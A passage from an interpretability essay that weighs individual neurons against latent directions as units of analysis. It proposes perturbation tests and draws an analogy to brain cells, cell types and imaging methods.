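which changes individual neurons but leaves the latent as it was. If the behaviour associated with the latent survives many realistic changes of this kind, and disappears when $e\cdot a$ changes, then the combination matters rather than any one neuron. If the behaviour instead follows one or two neurons whatever the latent does, the latent adds little. Good descriptions of neurons would count for more if they also outperformed descriptions of random combinations of the same neurons, and of neurons in an untrained network.

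Wes Gurnee and colleagues found clear counterparts across GPT-2 models for very few neurons, so even a neuron with one clear function may exist in only one network. Neurons are therefore stable units for studying a particular model, but they usually don't help predict what another model will contain.

The brain has a similar distinction between individuals and classes. A cell is a physical object with a membrane, and it can be found without choosing a number of clusters. A cell type is a class of cells, so the existence of cells doesn't determine where one type ends and another begins. Microstates and parcels don't even have a ready-made unit of the right size to be compared with. Electrodes and fMRI locations belong to the instrument, and each combines the activity of many thousands of cells, while a single cell is far too small to compare with a scalp map or a region of cortex.
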